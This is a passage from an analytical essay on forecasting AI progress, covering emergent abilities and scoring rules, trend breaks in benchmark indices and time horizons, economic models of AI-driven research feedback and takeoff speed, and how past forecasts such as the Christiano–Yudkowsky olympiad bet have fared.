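Rockets gained range gradually, but their ability to cross an ocean appeared all at once because a partial crossing didn't count. Many AI tests also give no credit for partial success. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Among the paper's many examples is a test of simple arithmetic, on which versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scores rose sharply.

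Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp jumps in ability often came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. When they scored arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

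A task with 20 steps shows how this happens. Suppose a model must get every step right, and its chance of success on each step is *p*, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of completing the task is *p* multiplied by itself 20 times, or *p*²⁰:

| Success on each step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
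| 99% | 82% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 70% to 80% makes almost no difference to how often it completes the whole task. On a test with 100 such tasks, models at 70% and 75% would probably both score zero. But a nine-point rise from 90% to 99% turns a model that usually fails the task into one that usually completes it.

A forecaster who knew the success rate per step, how fast it was rising and the number of steps could have calculated the last column years ahead. In practice, the steps are hard to define and their outcomes aren't independent. A model may also learn to notice and repair its mistakes, which wouldn't show up in measurements of first attempts. If a model that gets 90% of steps right starts to catch and repair half its errors, its effective rate rises to 95%, and its success on the whole task triples from 12% to 36%.

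When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, scores can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. But people often want fully correct answers. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that fails to run may be worth nothing, so a model's usefulness can also jump while its underlying skill improves smoothly.

Overall performance can also rise smoothly because jumps on individual tasks happen at different model sizes. For example, if a test has 1,000 tasks and each goes from impossible to easy at a different model size, the share of tasks solved will rise steadily. A simple trend can then forecast the average well, but not when a particular ability will arrive, such as the ability to do AI research unaided.

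Later work has found that forecasting single tasks is difficult but not always hopeless. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and one wrong answer 40%, and a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model is better at recognising the right answer but still picks the wrong one. To predict its score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

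Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes in how researchers set up a test could change the pattern completely. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, however, Krajewski and colleagues (2025) found that a simple curve relating accuracy directly to the computing power used in training worked well on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training data to model size stayed fixed. Companies often change much more than the amount of computing power when they train their most advanced models, so the curve may not work as well for those models.

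The smoother measures are still attractive for tracking the whole field. In November 2026 the AI commentator thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had shared how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and had proposed using it to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A published series would let outsiders see whether training was speeding up, though Gwern's objection to inferring abilities from prediction error would still apply.

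### Jumps in level and changes in slope

A jump in level and a change in slope both break a trend, but a jump causes a fixed forecasting error, while a change in slope causes one that starts at zero and grows. Suppose an index has been rising by six points a year. If it jumps by six points and then returns to its old rate, a forecaster who keeps extending the old trend will stay one year behind. If its rate doubles instead, the forecaster will be one year behind after one year and three years behind after three.

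AI has recently had both a jump and a change of slope. Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to the best scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

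That analysis couldn't detect a jump in level, because it required the two parts of the line to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this requirement and compared eight kinds of curve. Epoch AI fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted later scores, mainly those within the next six months. On three of four measures, separate lines for "reasoning" models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a slope about two to three times as steep.

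Figures that Epoch AI published with data from September 2026 make it possible to separate the initial jump from the steeper slope that followed. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. The older line was rising by about 6.4 points a year, so the jump of 4.7 points was equal to roughly nine months of progress. By 9 June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line would have reached only about 144 if it had continued. The gap had grown to almost three years of progress at the earlier rate, mostly because the reasoning line was steeper.

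Neither effect comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity, but few AI measures could reach it. METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would mean a 140,000-fold increase at once, from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take about 70 years of full-time work. The technologies in AI Impacts' collection mostly improved much more slowly, so we can't use their record to estimate how often AI will jump ahead by one or two years of progress. Jumps of that size may be enough to undermine a forecast or a law.

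The time horizon also began to grow faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the faster rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, summarises the change as a doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven. Two years at the faster rate would make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implies and put AI two years ahead of it.

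The size of this change depends on which success rate one uses. One commenter on the post looked at horizons for 80% success instead of the usual 50% and saw little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise as reinforcement learning grew, and then something like the old slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. That would be a one-time jump in level. Other commenters suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. Epoch AI, using earlier data, had estimated a speed-up of only 40%, beginning in October 2024.

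The post's author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of the available computing power. METR's tasks may not show whether this happened. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

Part of the disagreement over Mythos was about which trend to compare it with. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that on Anthropic's internal index, the model appeared to be about six months' progress ahead of its predecessor after only two months, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's scale. A reader pointed out that both comparisons used the same underlying data. The first compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models, and the second with the best models from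 every company. Anthropic had been behind, so a jump in its own series could partly reflect catching up. Todd also suspected an unusually large increase in training compute, and warned that a single model was too little evidence for a new trend.

The ECI hasn't slowed down since. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Epoch AI's September projection for that week was 168, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, so the score was about five months ahead of the projection and just below the top of the range. Even with a good model, one result in 20 should be that high by chance. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes, so the new score may not be strictly comparable with the old projection.

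The ECI's arbitrary units also make its slopes hard to interpret. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper end of the ECI would turn a steady trend into an accelerating one without any change in the AI systems. The models would stay in the same order, so "better than every earlier model" is a safer claim than "improving twice as fast". This objection applies less to time horizons because they have a natural unit, but they cover a narrower range of work.

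The breadth of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI found it in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, which all lean towards programming or mathematics. In those fields a computer can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on it, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

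Forecasters also learned of the new slope some time after it began. METR's original report in March 2025 suggested that progress might have sped up during 2024, but this was based on only six data points. Epoch AI's analysis places the bend in April 2024, and the evidence for it became much stronger only in January 2026, nearly two years later. If progress sped up again by a similar factor, forecasters might need another year or more of results to be sure.

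### The surge in mathematics

The most dramatic recent rise came in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, and contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

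The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The change in problems can't account for much of the rise. The early score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if 42% of those 50 had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score on the rest would have been only about 9%.

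Steady improvement in mathematical skill can also produce such a steep rise, because a percentage score is limited to between 0 and 100 and so follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose all the problems are equally hard, and a model's odds of solving one grow by the same factor every month. A score that rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months would pass through 22%, 59% and 89% at equal intervals. Extending the first rise of 17 points in a straight line would have given a prediction of 73% at the end. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would spread the rise over a longer time, so passing through the whole tier in 14 months still required a large gain in ability. The fitted ECI line rose by about 16 points over the same period, as much as it would have in two and a half years at the rate before reasoning models.

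Once models solve every problem in a mathematics benchmark, it can't measure further progress, and attention shifts to questions that mathematicians haven't answered. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

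A month later, thezvi wrote that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. By this account, Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can confirm that a Lean proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture.

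If the result holds up, it is hard to say how many years ahead of trend it came, because a conjecture is either proved or not and so has no earlier values to extrapolate from. A forecaster could have judged from FrontierMath scores that models were getting much better at research mathematics. But to put a probability on this proof, they would also have needed to estimate how much harder the Riemann Hypothesis was than anything in Tier 4, which no benchmark measured.

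## Why small errors about feedback become large errors about speed

None of the technologies in AI Impacts' collection designed its own successors. If AI systems take over AI research, the record of past jumps may be a poor guide, and forecasters need another way to estimate how fast AI would progress. Economists have adapted a standard model of technological progress for this purpose. In that model, progress speeds up or fizzles out depending on a small difference in one number, which nobody can yet measure well.

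Developers already use AI in their research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see this as the early stages of Good's intelligence explosion and others who see ordinary tools, like spreadsheets replacing paper. Both groups could be looking at the same feedback loop and disagreeing about its strength.

### How research feeds back into itself

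Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. Let E be research input, such as the number of researchers. In a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, the amount by which A improves in a given time is proportional to

E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research input helps. Economists usually take it to be below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

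The returns parameter r, equal to λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. While people do this work, research input E grows only as fast as companies hire and spend. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, companies have to multiply research input by 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the growth rate gives

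growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so r has a threshold at 1, like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's fission analogy. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows. At exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate.

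This calculation holds hardware fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from other loops that could drive an explosion. Better chips would add to the feedback, but only as fast as companies could build the factories.

Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research input therefore doubled just over four times in four decades, while density doubled about 20 times, which puts r near 5. Chip progress didn't accelerate explosively, because better chips didn't replace the researchers. For AI software, the test is whether each doubling of efficiency takes more or less than a doubling of research input.

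### Two worlds that start alike

Suppose AI does all AI research in two worlds, and software efficiency takes 12 months to double for the first time in both. The difficulty exponent is 1 in both, so r equals λ, which is 1.2 in the accelerating world and 0.8 in the slowing world.

The second doubling takes 12 × 2^(−0.2) = 10.4 months in the accelerating world and 12 × 2^0.2 = 13.8 months in the slowing world. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take about 70 months in the accelerating world and about 242 months (20 years) in the slowing world.

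| Time since the start | Efficiency gain in the accelerating world | Efficiency gain in the slowing world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 4.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 years | 12 times | 6.3 times |
| 4 years | 38 times | 10 times |
| 5 years | 183 times | 16 times |
| 7 years | about 137,000 times | 35 times |

After two years, software in the accelerating world is only about a fifth more efficient than in the slowing world. Researchers can't measure efficiency that precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates of how quickly efficiency has improved across the whole process of building a model, including one of 3.5 times a year and another of 10 times a year.

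A forecaster could therefore have the right equation, misjudge r by 0.4, and expect a 35-fold gain over seven years when the true gain was 137,000-fold. The mistake would probably become obvious by the fourth year, when the true gain would be almost four times the forecast. By then, the thousandfold gain would be less than two years away.

The present speed of progress is weak evidence about r. If the slowing world's first doubling took three months instead of 12, that world would complete ten doublings in about 61 months, ahead of the accelerating world. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and likewise concludes that AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that it can be rapid without being self-amplifying.

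A forecaster who knew r exactly could predict whether progress will accelerate, but not how sharply, because that depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 87%, so ten doublings take about 90 months instead of 70.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy puts this kind of feedback into a model that also lets hardware and spending grow. The model measures progress as growth in "effective compute", which is software efficiency multiplied by computing power per dollar and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. As effective compute rises, AI can perform a larger share of cognitive tasks.

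Davidson's best guess was that getting from 20% of tasks to 100% would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how long developers would take to achieve that increase. In a simple version where AI doesn't help with research, effective compute grows about threefold a year, and the increase takes eight years. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks in more detail raised the estimate to 12 years. Letting AI automate a growing share of research and of the wider economy reduced it to five.

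Davidson also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, but takeoff finished within 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and took more than 12.5 years in another tenth. He reached his own probabilities by using his judgement to adjust these results for jumps the model couldn't represent and for delays in training and deploying AI.

The answer also depends on how hard human-level AI is to build. Davidson's median guess was that training it with 2020 methods would take 10^36 calculations. If it took only about 10^31, he would raise the chance of a takeoff under one year from about 25% to about 40%. In that case the gap would probably be smaller, and companies could cross much of it by devoting a larger share of the world's existing chips to one training run.

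The model assumes that abilities improve continuously with research effort, so its results can't be evidence against Yudkowsky's thresholds. It also leaves out training data, which has since become a larger concern.

### Estimating r from AI's own history

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) works out what those values would mean if AI did all the research.

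Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

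Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three contain the r values of both imaginary worlds. If β is still 1.01 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, an r of 2.09 makes progress ten times as fast in under eight months. With an r of 0.73, each doubling takes 21% longer than the last, so progress never speeds up.

The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as an obstacle. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. But if β stayed at 1.01 instead, r would fall just below 1 and the speed-up would never come. Researchers would have to refit both exponents to the data to find out which case is closer to the truth.

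Other problems could push the estimate either way:

- Computing power grew alongside software in the years the data covers. If some of the apparent software gains depended on bigger computers, r would be lower with hardware fixed.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools. Including them could raise r.
- Ho and Whitfill counted the authors of published papers to measure research input. That can overstate or understate r, depending on how quickly related fields were growing.
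- The estimates use gains in training efficiency, but only gains in running efficiency directly let a company run more AI researchers.

The size of the AI workforce is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

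The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden gain from this larger workforce. Even if λ were only 0.3, a workforce a thousand times as large would immediately make progress about eight times as fast. But economists have tested these equations on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, and no field has ever suddenly multiplied its number of researchers by a thousand.

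### Bottlenecks that could weaken the loop

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose labour contributes 60% of research input and experiments contribute 40%, meaning that doubling labour alone multiplies input by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, r must be above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for progress to accelerate. Progress would therefore slow down with an r of 1.5, even though that is above the usual threshold.

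Nobody knows how much this constraint would limit progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but their findings were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. It remains possible if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Millions of AI researchers might ease the constraint by finding better ways to extrapolate from small experiments, but the estimates don't show whether they would succeed.

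Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computing costs come from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. As with research that AI can only half automate, the part it can't improve limits the overall gain. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early gains would greatly overestimate the later ones.

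An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI may become excellent at problems where a computer can check the answer, including many in software optimisation and mathematics, without improving as much at other work. Software efficiency would then improve faster, perhaps much faster, while the wider economy showed little sign of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities, though discoveries in narrow fields could later spread.

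Feedback through the economy could accelerate AI progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so on its own. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which improve AI further. This feedback is slower than the software loop because people have to build the chips and data centres.

### How long each round takes

If the equation held forever, the accelerating world would fit infinitely many doublings into about 93 months. In practice, something must stop that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the most neglected constraint is generation time, the time AI takes to build an improved successor and put it to work.

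Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. If the system improves continuously, its ability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If it upgrades itself only once per unit of time, and each upgrade adds the square of its current ability, its ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is still explosive, but the ability never becomes infinite. Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between upgrades shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

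Long training runs can now take three months or more. Developers might shorten the time between generations by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training each new one from scratch, but nobody knows by how much. A minimum time per generation rules out the most extreme forecasts, but not a takeoff of a few months. It also gives people outside the company a little more time, because even very large improvements would arrive in separate steps.

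Ord adds that most of these models concern the efficiency of AI labour and not its intelligence. They describe more copies of a researcher who is about as good as a human. If one brilliant researcher can do things that a million mediocre ones can't, growth could be faster than the models predict.

### Where the main estimates stood in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether today's loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition follows a small improvement once around the loop:

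1. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the ECI.
2. If each ECI point raises research input by about 15%, those 0.065 points raise it by 1%.
3. Software efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year, which suggests that a 1% rise in research input eventually yields another 1% gain in efficiency.

The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in early 2026, after a gain of roughly 16 ECI points since February 2025. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be to sustain itself.

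This result could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and if the real gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. But they also think each point has recently been worth more. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last nine points, the loop had already reached the threshold. The threshold would fall to about 9% if a 1% rise in research input yielded a 1.7% gain in efficiency. That figure is within Ho and Whitfill's range, though they measured research input differently.

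In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They thought the most uncertain link was how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms. METR has since tried to measure AI's contribution using Anthropic's internal data.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that faster progress would require exponentially more computing power and money. If he is right, the productivity gains per ECI point would have to grow several-fold before the loop could sustain itself, and forecasters should have time to notice that growth.

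The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and they conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This evidence is relevant, but it can't settle whether an explosion is likely, because the resources needed would rise in both the accelerating world and the slowing one. The size of the increase matters more. With people doing the research, each doubling of efficiency would require about 1.8 times as much research input as the previous doubling in the accelerating world, and 2.4 times as much in the slowing world.

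| Source | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times as fast in about 17 months | r stays near its central estimates, and neither computing power nor data gets in the way |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop is too weak now but seems to be strengthening | Self-reported productivity gains are roughly right or too high, and software efficiency grows in step with research input |
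| Naam | The loop is five to ten times too weak | AI still automates only short tasks, and diminishing returns are steep |
| Garicano and Imas | An explosion is less likely than many people think | The rising cost of progress reflects ideas getting harder to find |

Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure describes a future in which AI does all the research, and they say that present productivity gains fall short of the threshold. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' view. Naam disagrees more deeply with both groups. He thinks the loop is much further from the threshold and sees less reason to expect AI to close the gap soon.

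### How far this limits forecasting

Much of this is ordinary uncertainty about parameters, which researchers could narrow if companies published how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. A company could also give randomly chosen teams more labour or more computing power and compare their results, though that would be expensive. Even asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, or twice as many chips, would help.

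A forecaster can also allow for uncertainty about r before anyone reduces it. Suppose someone's best estimate is 0.8 and their errors follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they give r only a 0.003% chance of being 1.2 or more, and they would get about 15 bits of surprise from being in the accelerating world. With a standard deviation of 0.4, which is much closer to the spread in the published estimates, the chance is 16% and the surprise is under three bits. The large surprise in the first case therefore comes from unjustified confidence about r rather than from the feedback itself.

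But better data might still not yield a precise date if r is near the threshold. Even if researchers knew that r was between 0.9 and 1.1, a far narrower range than any current estimate, the ten doublings in the two-world example could take from 7.5 to 14 years.

Some of the uncertainty is about the equation itself, as well as the numbers in it. Past data comes from human researchers whose computing power kept growing, so it can't show directly whether r would stay the same for millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips, or which bottleneck would limit them first. Companies will learn some of this only as AI takes over more of the work, when each doubling may already be taking less time than the last.

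Feedback therefore limits how precisely anyone can forecast the speed of a takeoff, but it doesn't make a fast one unforeseeable. Careful forecasters who know the published estimates have good reason to assign substantial probability to both a rapid acceleration and a fizzle. They would be badly surprised if they chose a single value of r, or extended the old trend and assumed that AI would never contribute much to its own development.

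## How AI forecasts have fared so far

People have put probabilities on AI milestones since at least 2021, and many of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened to see whether forecasters used wide enough ranges. Most forecasters expected slower progress on tests of AI ability than occurred, but on other questions they were often right or erred in the opposite direction.

### The olympiad bet

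In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement they could settle, about how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defines the question as whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the normal time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

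In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as gold-medal standard. OpenAI reported a similar result, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Neither company's system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the terms of the bet, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen.

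Gold surprised both men, by 3.6 bits for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Some readers of the post in 2022 thought gold was more likely than either man did. One commenter gave it 30%. Another guessed that most people working in deep learning would give it more than 16%, and a user of a new prediction market on the question reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. Christiano was uneasy about this because he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

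### How much the result favoured Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and one who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 would still favour him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. It would take five independent wins of this strength to bring a neutral observer above 95% confidence in Yudkowsky.

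Even one bit may be too large an update toward Yudkowsky. Christiano first suggested that observers should double Yudkowsky's weight, but moved this to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither man had studied the question for long. The commenter would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. The size of Yudkowsky's win also depended on a late revision to Christiano's forecast. According to Christiano's clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he had said less than 4% before he looked at actual problems and medal thresholds. If he had stayed at 4%, Yudkowsky would have won two bits.

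These bits concern skill at forecasting the olympiad. Christiano separately wrote in advance that a gold medal might move his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. That shift in odds, from 3:7 to 1:1, implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be fast as otherwise. Combined with his overall 8% probability of gold, this means roughly a 13% chance of gold in worlds with a fast takeoff and 6% in the others. By conservation of expected evidence, failure to win gold should have lowered his 30% only slightly, to about 28%.

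Christiano's reason was that an early gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the slow growth of models does. Someone who doesn't accept that link has no reason to make the same update. Christiano also said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

He listed several things the bet would hardly test, because there was almost no trend in olympiad performance to extrapolate, few people had invested in proving theorems by computer, and the skill had little economic value. The result is therefore very little evidence about whether crowded fields progress smoothly, or whether investors will pay for weaker versions of a valuable technology. The two men's disagreement about takeoff rests mostly on those questions. They had also looked for events that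 Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but found none that would resolve in time.

### What a tournament expected in 2022

A much larger group forecast the same event in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part, and that 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, which is 5.4 bits of surprise. The experts gave it 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure.

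Both groups also underestimated three language-model benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes:

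| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts weren't bad, since only the olympiad result greatly surprised them. The superforecasters did clearly worse on these four questions, but across all 38 the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

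Individual forecasters also did no better than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. The Institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Simple rules suit such questions but do worst when change is abrupt.

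The tournament had a precedent in mid-2021, when the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. He later repeated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that results on benchmarks such as MATH fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, so their ranges were too narrow as well as too low. Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and the superforecasters hired through the platform Hypermind missed by the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underpredicted by more than the forecasters did. In both accounts, progress exceeded both groups' expectations.

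### A better year for forecasters

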